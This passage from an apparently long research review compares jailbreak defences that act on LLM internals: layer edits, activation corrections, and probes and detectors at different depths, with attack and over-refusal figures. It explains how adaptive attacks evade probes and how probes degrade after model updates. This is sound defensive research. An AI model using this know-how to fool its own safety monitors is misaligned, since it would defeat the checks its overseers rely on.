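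The same pattern can appear at layer 12. Without the comparison with the prompt, the signal was almost always positive and the guard could reverse the layer at nearly every token. It then blocked 94% of attacks but also refused 78% of harmless prompts. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard is at the right depth unless the guard also lets harmless prompts through.

Extending TERM from the last 8 tokens to the last 128 raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 15.6% and lowered the share of attacks blocked from 99% to 98%. TERM reverses whatever the layer adds, so applying it to more tokens causes more interference. The low-rank correction, however, benefits from more tokens because it is trained to bring each one closer to its original state.

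The guard's benefit also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of blocked attacks only from 66.7% to 68.4%. In Qwen3-14B, it newly blocked 15.9% of attack prompts but let through 8.6% that the unguarded model had blocked. The researchers have not yet tested attacks designed to get past the guard.

### Skipping suspicious layers

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a small classifier for each layer to estimate, from the activations, the probability that a prompt is a jailbreak. When the estimate for a layer exceeds 70%, the guard skips that layer.

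The test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed, so that any protection would have to come from the guard. The guard stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention blocks stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 harmless answers.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent text as a successful block, but a model that can no longer refuse may well produce such text when several of its layers are skipped. They give no figure for the unguarded model and did not test skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers. The harmless prompts are only a partial control, because the classifiers were meant to keep most layers active for those prompts.

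The experiment also provides almost no evidence about the effect of depth. The guard selects layers separately for each prompt, and the paper does not report which ones. The classifiers could already separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in early layers, but the researchers caution that good separation at a layer does not mean that the layer causes the jailbreak.

### Editing the weights of one layer

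An older experiment allows a cleaner comparison. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, the pruning study behind the idea of safety layers, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found layers whose removal made models answer harmful requests. They then trained the weights of selected layers in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, so that the last few would all favour a refusal.

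The table averages the success of four attack methods (PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception). MT-Bench rates the helpfulness of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Layers edited | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the early layers, but editing layer 13 gave nearly as much protection as editing layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. Editing layer 26 gave much less protection. The pattern is less clear for groups of layers, since editing layers 2 to 6 together with layers 26 to 28 gave less protection than editing layer 4 alone.

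Layer 26 was at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the attack. Edits were scored during training by their effect on layers 29 to 31, and an edit at layer 26 has only a few layers in which to produce that effect, while an edit at layer 4 can change how more than 20 later layers process the prompt.

The researchers trained the model to refuse plain harmful requests and showed it no jailbreaks at this stage. An edit at layer 4 therefore cannot have learned to remove a jailbreak's particular perturbation before it grows. It more likely made refusal strong enough to withstand the perturbation.

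In a separate analysis, they changed 50 jailbreaks a few tokens at a time until the model refused each one. The activations of each jailbreak and its refused counterpart stayed similar through the middle layers and clearly diverged only in the late ones. They conclude that jailbreaks mainly interfere with later layers. Yet an edit at layer 4 helped, while an edit at layer 26, close to where the difference was largest, barely helped.

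### A defensive vector in the later layers

One successful guard acts fairly late. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, add an extra position after the user's prompt and hide it from the other tokens in the early layers. At a chosen layer, a small network uses the last prompt token's vector to compute a new vector for the extra position. In the remaining layers, later tokens can attend to this position as if it were part of the prompt. The model's own weights stay fixed.

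The researchers trained the small network to produce refusals for harmful prompts and useful answers for harmless ones, using 50 examples of GCG and hand-written jailbreaks. They then tested it on nine kinds of harmful prompt, seven of which did not appear in training.

| Model | Attack success, no guard | Fixed vector | Vector chosen for each prompt | Harmless prompts answered, no guard → full guard |
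|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% → 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% → 94.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% → 95.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% → 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% → 95.6% |

Obidov and colleagues placed the guard between 62 and 81% of the way through these models, at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts had the lowest cosine similarity, reasoning that the model distinguishes them best there. They did not try the guard at other layers, so the results show that this depth can work but not that it is the best.

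The fixed vector, a useful control, was added at the same layer and used the same training examples, but it reduced attacks substantially in only one of the five models. Depth alone therefore does not explain the guard's success. The small network has to recognise the prompt to choose the right vector, which makes it partly a detector. The researchers report no attack that searches for prompts this network misclassifies, a test that is also needed for probes.

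### Has the perturbation spread too far?

He et al. argue that their guard performs poorly at late layers because the perturbation has by then passed through so many earlier layers that a low-rank correction is less able to remove it. This sounds plausible, but it is an inference, because they measured how often attacks succeeded with the guard at each depth and did not measure the perturbation itself.

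If "spread" means that the perturbation has grown longer, that alone doesn't prevent the guard from correcting it. A correction that overwrites a coordinate with a fixed value removes a perturbation of 100 along that direction as completely as a perturbation of 1. The hard part is working out what value the original prompt would have produced.

The perturbation could also have spread to more tokens. This is a problem in the middle of the network, as the window experiment shows. It matters less near the end, because the classifier reads only the last token and few attention layers remain to carry the perturbation there from other tokens. After the last layer, restoring the last token's vector would restore the original classification, however much the attack had changed the other tokens' vectors.

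Finally, the perturbation could occupy more directions than the guard can edit. Correction improved steeply when the guard could edit 64 directions instead of 4, so this limit matters, but the researchers tested it only at layer 8 of Llama. If spreading were the cause, a late correction would need more directions than an early one to work equally well. The Jacobian measurements of Fernando and Guitchounts suggest the opposite, since successive layers compress perturbations into fewer directions. However, their method left out the paths between tokens, so this result may not apply to a suffix.

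A different explanation is that too few layers remain after a late guard to make use of its correction. In the extreme case, a low-rank correction after the last layer is followed only by a normalisation step and the linear classifier. The correction is a linear map plus a constant, so, apart from the normalisation, the correction and classifier together amount to a single linear classifier applied to the same vector. That vector comes from one token, so correcting the other 19 has no effect. But after a correction at layer 12 of Pythia, another 12 layers can use all 20 corrected tokens and may compensate for small errors in the correction.

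This would also explain why editing layer 26 of Mistral achieved so little. It also fits the defensive vector, which is introduced late but leaves about a fifth to two fifths of the layers to respond to it, and comes from a network that can itself do some nonlinear computation. TERM's results at layer 24 are a further reason to doubt that attacks become impossible to stop once they have passed through most of the model. Neither of these guards has to recover the original activations, though, so a perturbation could be too complex to undo and still be easy to override with a refusal.

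Nobody has run the experiment that would separate the explanations. Researchers would apply the same correction at several depths and measure, at each one, how many directions the suffix's perturbation occupies and how much of it the correction removes. They would then replace the late low-rank correction with a small nonlinear network of the same size. If the network succeeded where the low-rank correction failed, that would mean the late guard had lacked computation. If both failed, and the perturbation occupied more directions in the late layers, the case for spreading as the explanation would be much stronger.

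## Reading activations to detect attacks

A detector that only reads activations can sit at any depth, even after the last layer, because no later layer has to act on what it finds. In the TERM experiments, moving the detection layer barely changed the share of attacks blocked. An early detector can stop the model before it has done most of its computation. Later activations combine more of the prompt, which gives a late detector more information to use. The choice of layer also depends on how well the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it.

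### Stopping the model early

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, made the case for early reading. They argue that a jailbreak still resembles a harmful request in the early layers and comes to resemble a harmless one only near the output, where the model produces a compliant answer. Their guard collects votes from the layers of a 32-layer model:

1. In advance, average the activations of harmless prompts at each layer, and do the same for harmful prompts that the model refuses.
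2. For a new prompt, count a layer as a vote for "harmful" if the prompt's activation there is closer to the harmful average, measured by cosine distance.
3. Add up the votes over the first 24 layers, and refuse if the total exceeds a limit (12 for Vicuna-7B, 11 for Llama-2-7B).

On 750 prompts from ten jailbreak methods, the guard cut the attack success rate from 87% to 8% in Vicuna and from 27% to 6% in Llama 2. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 96% to 89% in Vicuna and from 94% to 92% in Llama 2. PAIR attacks still succeeded 30% of the time in Vicuna and 40% in Llama 2. With about 90% of harmless prompts still answered, attack success in Vicuna was 5% higher when all 32 layers voted than when 24 did.

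If the votes at the first 13 layers are all "harmful", the guard can stop Vicuna there and avoid about 60% of the work of reading the prompt and all the work of writing an answer. But harmless prompts still pass through every layer, so if one request in 10,000 is an attack, stopping attacks early saves almost no work overall. The guard saves more by not needing a second model, since each vote takes only two comparisons between vectors.

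The evidence that early layers recognise jailbreaks is weaker than these results suggest. In a separate test, classifiers at every layer up to the 12th were more than 80% accurate on harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. This figure seems to cover only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The harmful and harmless prompts came from ordinary chat traffic, where they probably also differ in topic. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the guard.

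### An accurate probe that blocked no adaptive attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested both topic and adaptive attacks. They trained linear probes on layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna-7B and evaluated them on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones written to match them. They set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions.

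| Test | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against matched harmless requests | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Plain harmful requests blocked | 21% | 89% |
| Adaptively attacked requests blocked | 0% | 0% |
| Matched harmless requests blocked | 7% | 26% |

The second row compares two harmless collections, so a pure harm detector would score 0.5. The layer-8 probe separated these collections better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, which means it mostly detected topic or style. The layer-16 probe was a much better harm detector, though it also responded to topic. Its threshold, meant to block 1% of harmless instructions, blocked 26% of the matched ones, so it did not transfer to new prompts.

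The adaptive attacker searched for prompts that would pass the probe and still get a harmful answer. Neither probe blocked any of the 300 resulting prompts. On the layer-16 probe, these prompts scored 66 points lower on average than the plain requests, and the highest was still about 5 points below the threshold. The attack succeeded 73% of the time with this probe and 74% without a guard. The probe's depth therefore made no difference to blocking attacked prompts, although it made a large difference for plain requests.

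A detector's block rate can greatly overstate the protection it provides. The layer-16 probe appeared to do better on Llama-2-7B because it blocked about half of the attacked requests, meaning that the search found no prompt for them that passed the probe. Without the probe, the attack had succeeded on only one of these requests. In another test on this model, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

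Of the seven guards in the study, only a separate 8-billion-parameter text classifier substantially reduced attack success on Vicuna, to 3%. The classifier did worse when a language model wrote the attacks instead, letting 19% through even though the attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

### Why several layers might be harder to fool

If a detector reads several layers, an attack prompt has to look harmless at all of them to evade it. This helps more if looking harmless at one layer makes it harder to look harmless at another.

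Suppose linear probes with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ read layer $a$ and a later layer $b$, and let $J$ be the product of the layer Jacobians between them. A small change $\delta$ to the activations at layer $a$ changes the two scores by about

$$w_a^\top\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_b^\top J\,\delta.$$

An attacker needs both numbers to be sufficiently negative. Because $\delta$ has thousands of entries, some choice of $\delta$ almost always meets both conditions. The exception is when $J^\top w_b$ points exactly opposite to $w_a$, so that lowering one score raises the other. Real attackers have less freedom, because they choose words rather than activations and also need the model to comply.

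Adding the second probe to the layer-16 probe gave no measurable extra protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a guard that used both probes and succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 73% against the layer-16 probe alone.

A detector can be stricter by requiring the whole pattern across layers to look normal. It can then flag a score that is too low as well as one that is too high, so an attacker has to reach a limited region instead of just crossing a threshold.

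### A fingerprint from three layers

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a detector of this kind for the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. They began with JBShield, an existing detector that looks for two concepts and reads one layer for each. Its developers had reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded against it on this model, but an attack that Derya and Sunar designed to evade it succeeded up to 53% of the time in their main tests.

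Their own detector measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. This gives a fingerprint $f$ of 15 numbers. The detector compares it with the fingerprints of 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance to each group:

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

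Here $\mu$ is the group's average fingerprint and $\Sigma$ describes how the fingerprint's 15 numbers vary together within the group. A deviation from the average counts for more where the group varies less. If the fingerprint were a single number with a standard deviation of 0.1, a deviation of 0.3 would give a distance of 3. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both groups. Plain harmful requests pass, so the model itself has to refuse them.

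The new detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts made to attack JBShield. It caught all of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% at a threshold meant to flag 1%. When an attacker had full knowledge of the new detector, the strongest attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

In these tests, the attacker could usually suppress refusal but could not also evade the detector. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. To jailbreak the model, the attacker has to move activations away from refusal, which they say makes the fingerprint look less harmless. But Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix brought the alignment with refusal close to that of harmless prompts, so suppressing refusal can also help evade a detector. A better explanation may be that controlling one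 layer gives only limited control over the next. In the attacks on JBShield, the activations lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but moved towards the harmful group by layer 32.

The 7% figure may also be too low. As printed, one part of the attack's objective rewards prompts for moving away from the harmless group, although the text describes the opposite. If the experiment used the printed formula, it did not test the strongest attack the paper describes.

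The detector also misses many ordinary jailbreaks. At the 5% threshold, it caught every prompt from five of nine standard attack methods, but only 88% from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. It had no jailbreak examples to learn from, which makes the task harder, and readable prompts like PAIR's produce fingerprints close to those of harmless requests. All the tests used one model, and none covered an attacker who can change the embeddings directly. Earlier attacks of that kind defeated Mahalanobis detectors that used thousands of raw activation values, so measuring more values does not by itself make a detector secure.

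### Following a prompt through every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses all the layers and replaces distances with ranks. Its method, MTK, stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts these 1,600 prompts by how close they are to the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest harmless one. If the five closest are harmful and the sixth is harmless, the rank is 6. In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

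The ranks across all layers form a trajectory. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks move between the two groups. A standard anomaly detector learns the usual trajectories of harmless prompts and flags any that differ, so it can be trained without jailbreaks. Its AUROC, averaged over ten attack methods, was between 0.92 and 0.95 in each of four models.

The researchers then tested MTK and four other detectors against attacks designed for each one. The other four caught at most 28% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B. MTK caught 76% on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B, while flagging about 5% of harmless prompts.

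HiddenDetect, one of the detectors that failed, also uses several layers. It adds up each layer's similarity to a refusal vector, so the attacker has to lower only one total. It caught 4% of attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. This suggests that how a detector combines layers matters at least as much as how many it reads.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped MTK. They multiplied the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate, which assumes the two are unrelated. If the prompts that escaped mostly worked, the true figures could be as high as 24% and 15%.

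MTK's ranks also change in jumps, so a gradient-based attacker can optimise only against an approximation of the detector. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from a weak approximation. In one of 27 attack settings on Llama 2, detection fell to 29%, but only 21% of those attacks jailbroke the model. Avoiding the detector can evidently make the jailbreak fail, though a better search might find prompts that evade detection and still jailbreak the model.

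MTK worked better with layers 16 to 31 than with layers 0 to 15, and best with all 32. EEG-Defender did worse when it included the last layers, but the two methods use late activations differently. When a jailbreak starts to look harmless near the output, EEG-Defender loses votes for "harmful". MTK can use that same change as a sign of an attack, because harmless prompts rarely show it.

The method also distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous. It flagged only 2% of these harmless prompts while catching 95% of ordinary GCG attacks. Its reference set included 200 harmless prompts of this kind. Adding similar examples to the training data of seven other detectors reduced false alarms on such prompts for all of them, but six then caught fewer attacks.

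### Anthropic's probe on every layer

Developers have also published results for probes built for commercial models, where cost and false alarms matter more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In this system, a linear probe reads the activations of every layer at once and updates its score with each token of the conversation, including those in the model's answer.

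Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may open with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that text a low score. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm.

On about 7,000 stored attempts by human testers, the all-layer probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The thresholds allowed each probe to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chat conversations. This is good evidence for reading many layers, but the attempts were recorded in advance, so they weren't designed to defeat these probes.

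The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, according to the paper. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

In the production design, the probe checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two text classifiers did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier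 that checked everything.

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack got such answers to all eight. The new system had 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier system with two text classifiers and no probe. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not evidence that the probe made the system more robust. The stronger result is that the new system used one-eighth of the compute without a visible loss of robustness.

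The testers could send queries and adapt to the system's responses. The search in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, however, could check every candidate prompt against the probe itself, which puts an attacker in a much stronger position.

### Google's probe on one middle layer

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read activations from a single layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt and are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

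All the probes in the comparison read the same layer, so the large differences between them come mostly from how they combine tokens. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests. The long prompts contained code and were usually hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
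|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe with attention weights | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Probe using the highest short window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging scores over all the tokens almost erases its signal. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a very long prompt contains many more harmless tokens that could score high. The probe the researchers selected averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It works well on long prompts even though it was trained only on short ones.

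Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reworded each harmful request once. The probe missed 42.5% of these reworded attacks, even though nobody had optimised them against it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The paper's overall error rate for this probe is much lower, at 2.6%, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 2.0%. This average counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a service whose users are overwhelmingly harmless, but a probe can miss many attacks and still have a low overall error rate.

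The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Sending only the prompts with uncertain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error ranges overlapped considerably.

### When the model underneath changes

A probe depends on the activations of one model, and developers update their models regularly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model and applied them unchanged to the next. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, and made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates.

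In most of the first nine comparisons, a chat model replaced its base model. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the worst case, from Mistral-7B to its chat version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine comparisons mostly covered new releases and further training of chat models. The share flagged at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

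AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case, so it was almost no help as a warning. It depends only on how prompts rank, so it stays the same if an update raises every score equally. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

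When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who checked only AUROC would not have noticed that the guard was catching half as many harmful prompts.

A more useful check runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimates how many now score above the threshold. Across many layers of the first group of models, this check caught 92% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. Using the stored prompts to set a new threshold brought false alarms back to within 4% of the target on average in the first nine comparisons, and required no new labels.

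The repair relies on those stored prompts, and corrupting 1% of them left the reset guard flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update. In three of five attempts, this attacker weakened detection of one category of harm without triggering either check. A further check on labelled harmful prompts, which they added afterwards, caught all three. Developers therefore need to keep some harmful examples private and test the guard on them after each update, as well as resetting the threshold on harmless ones.
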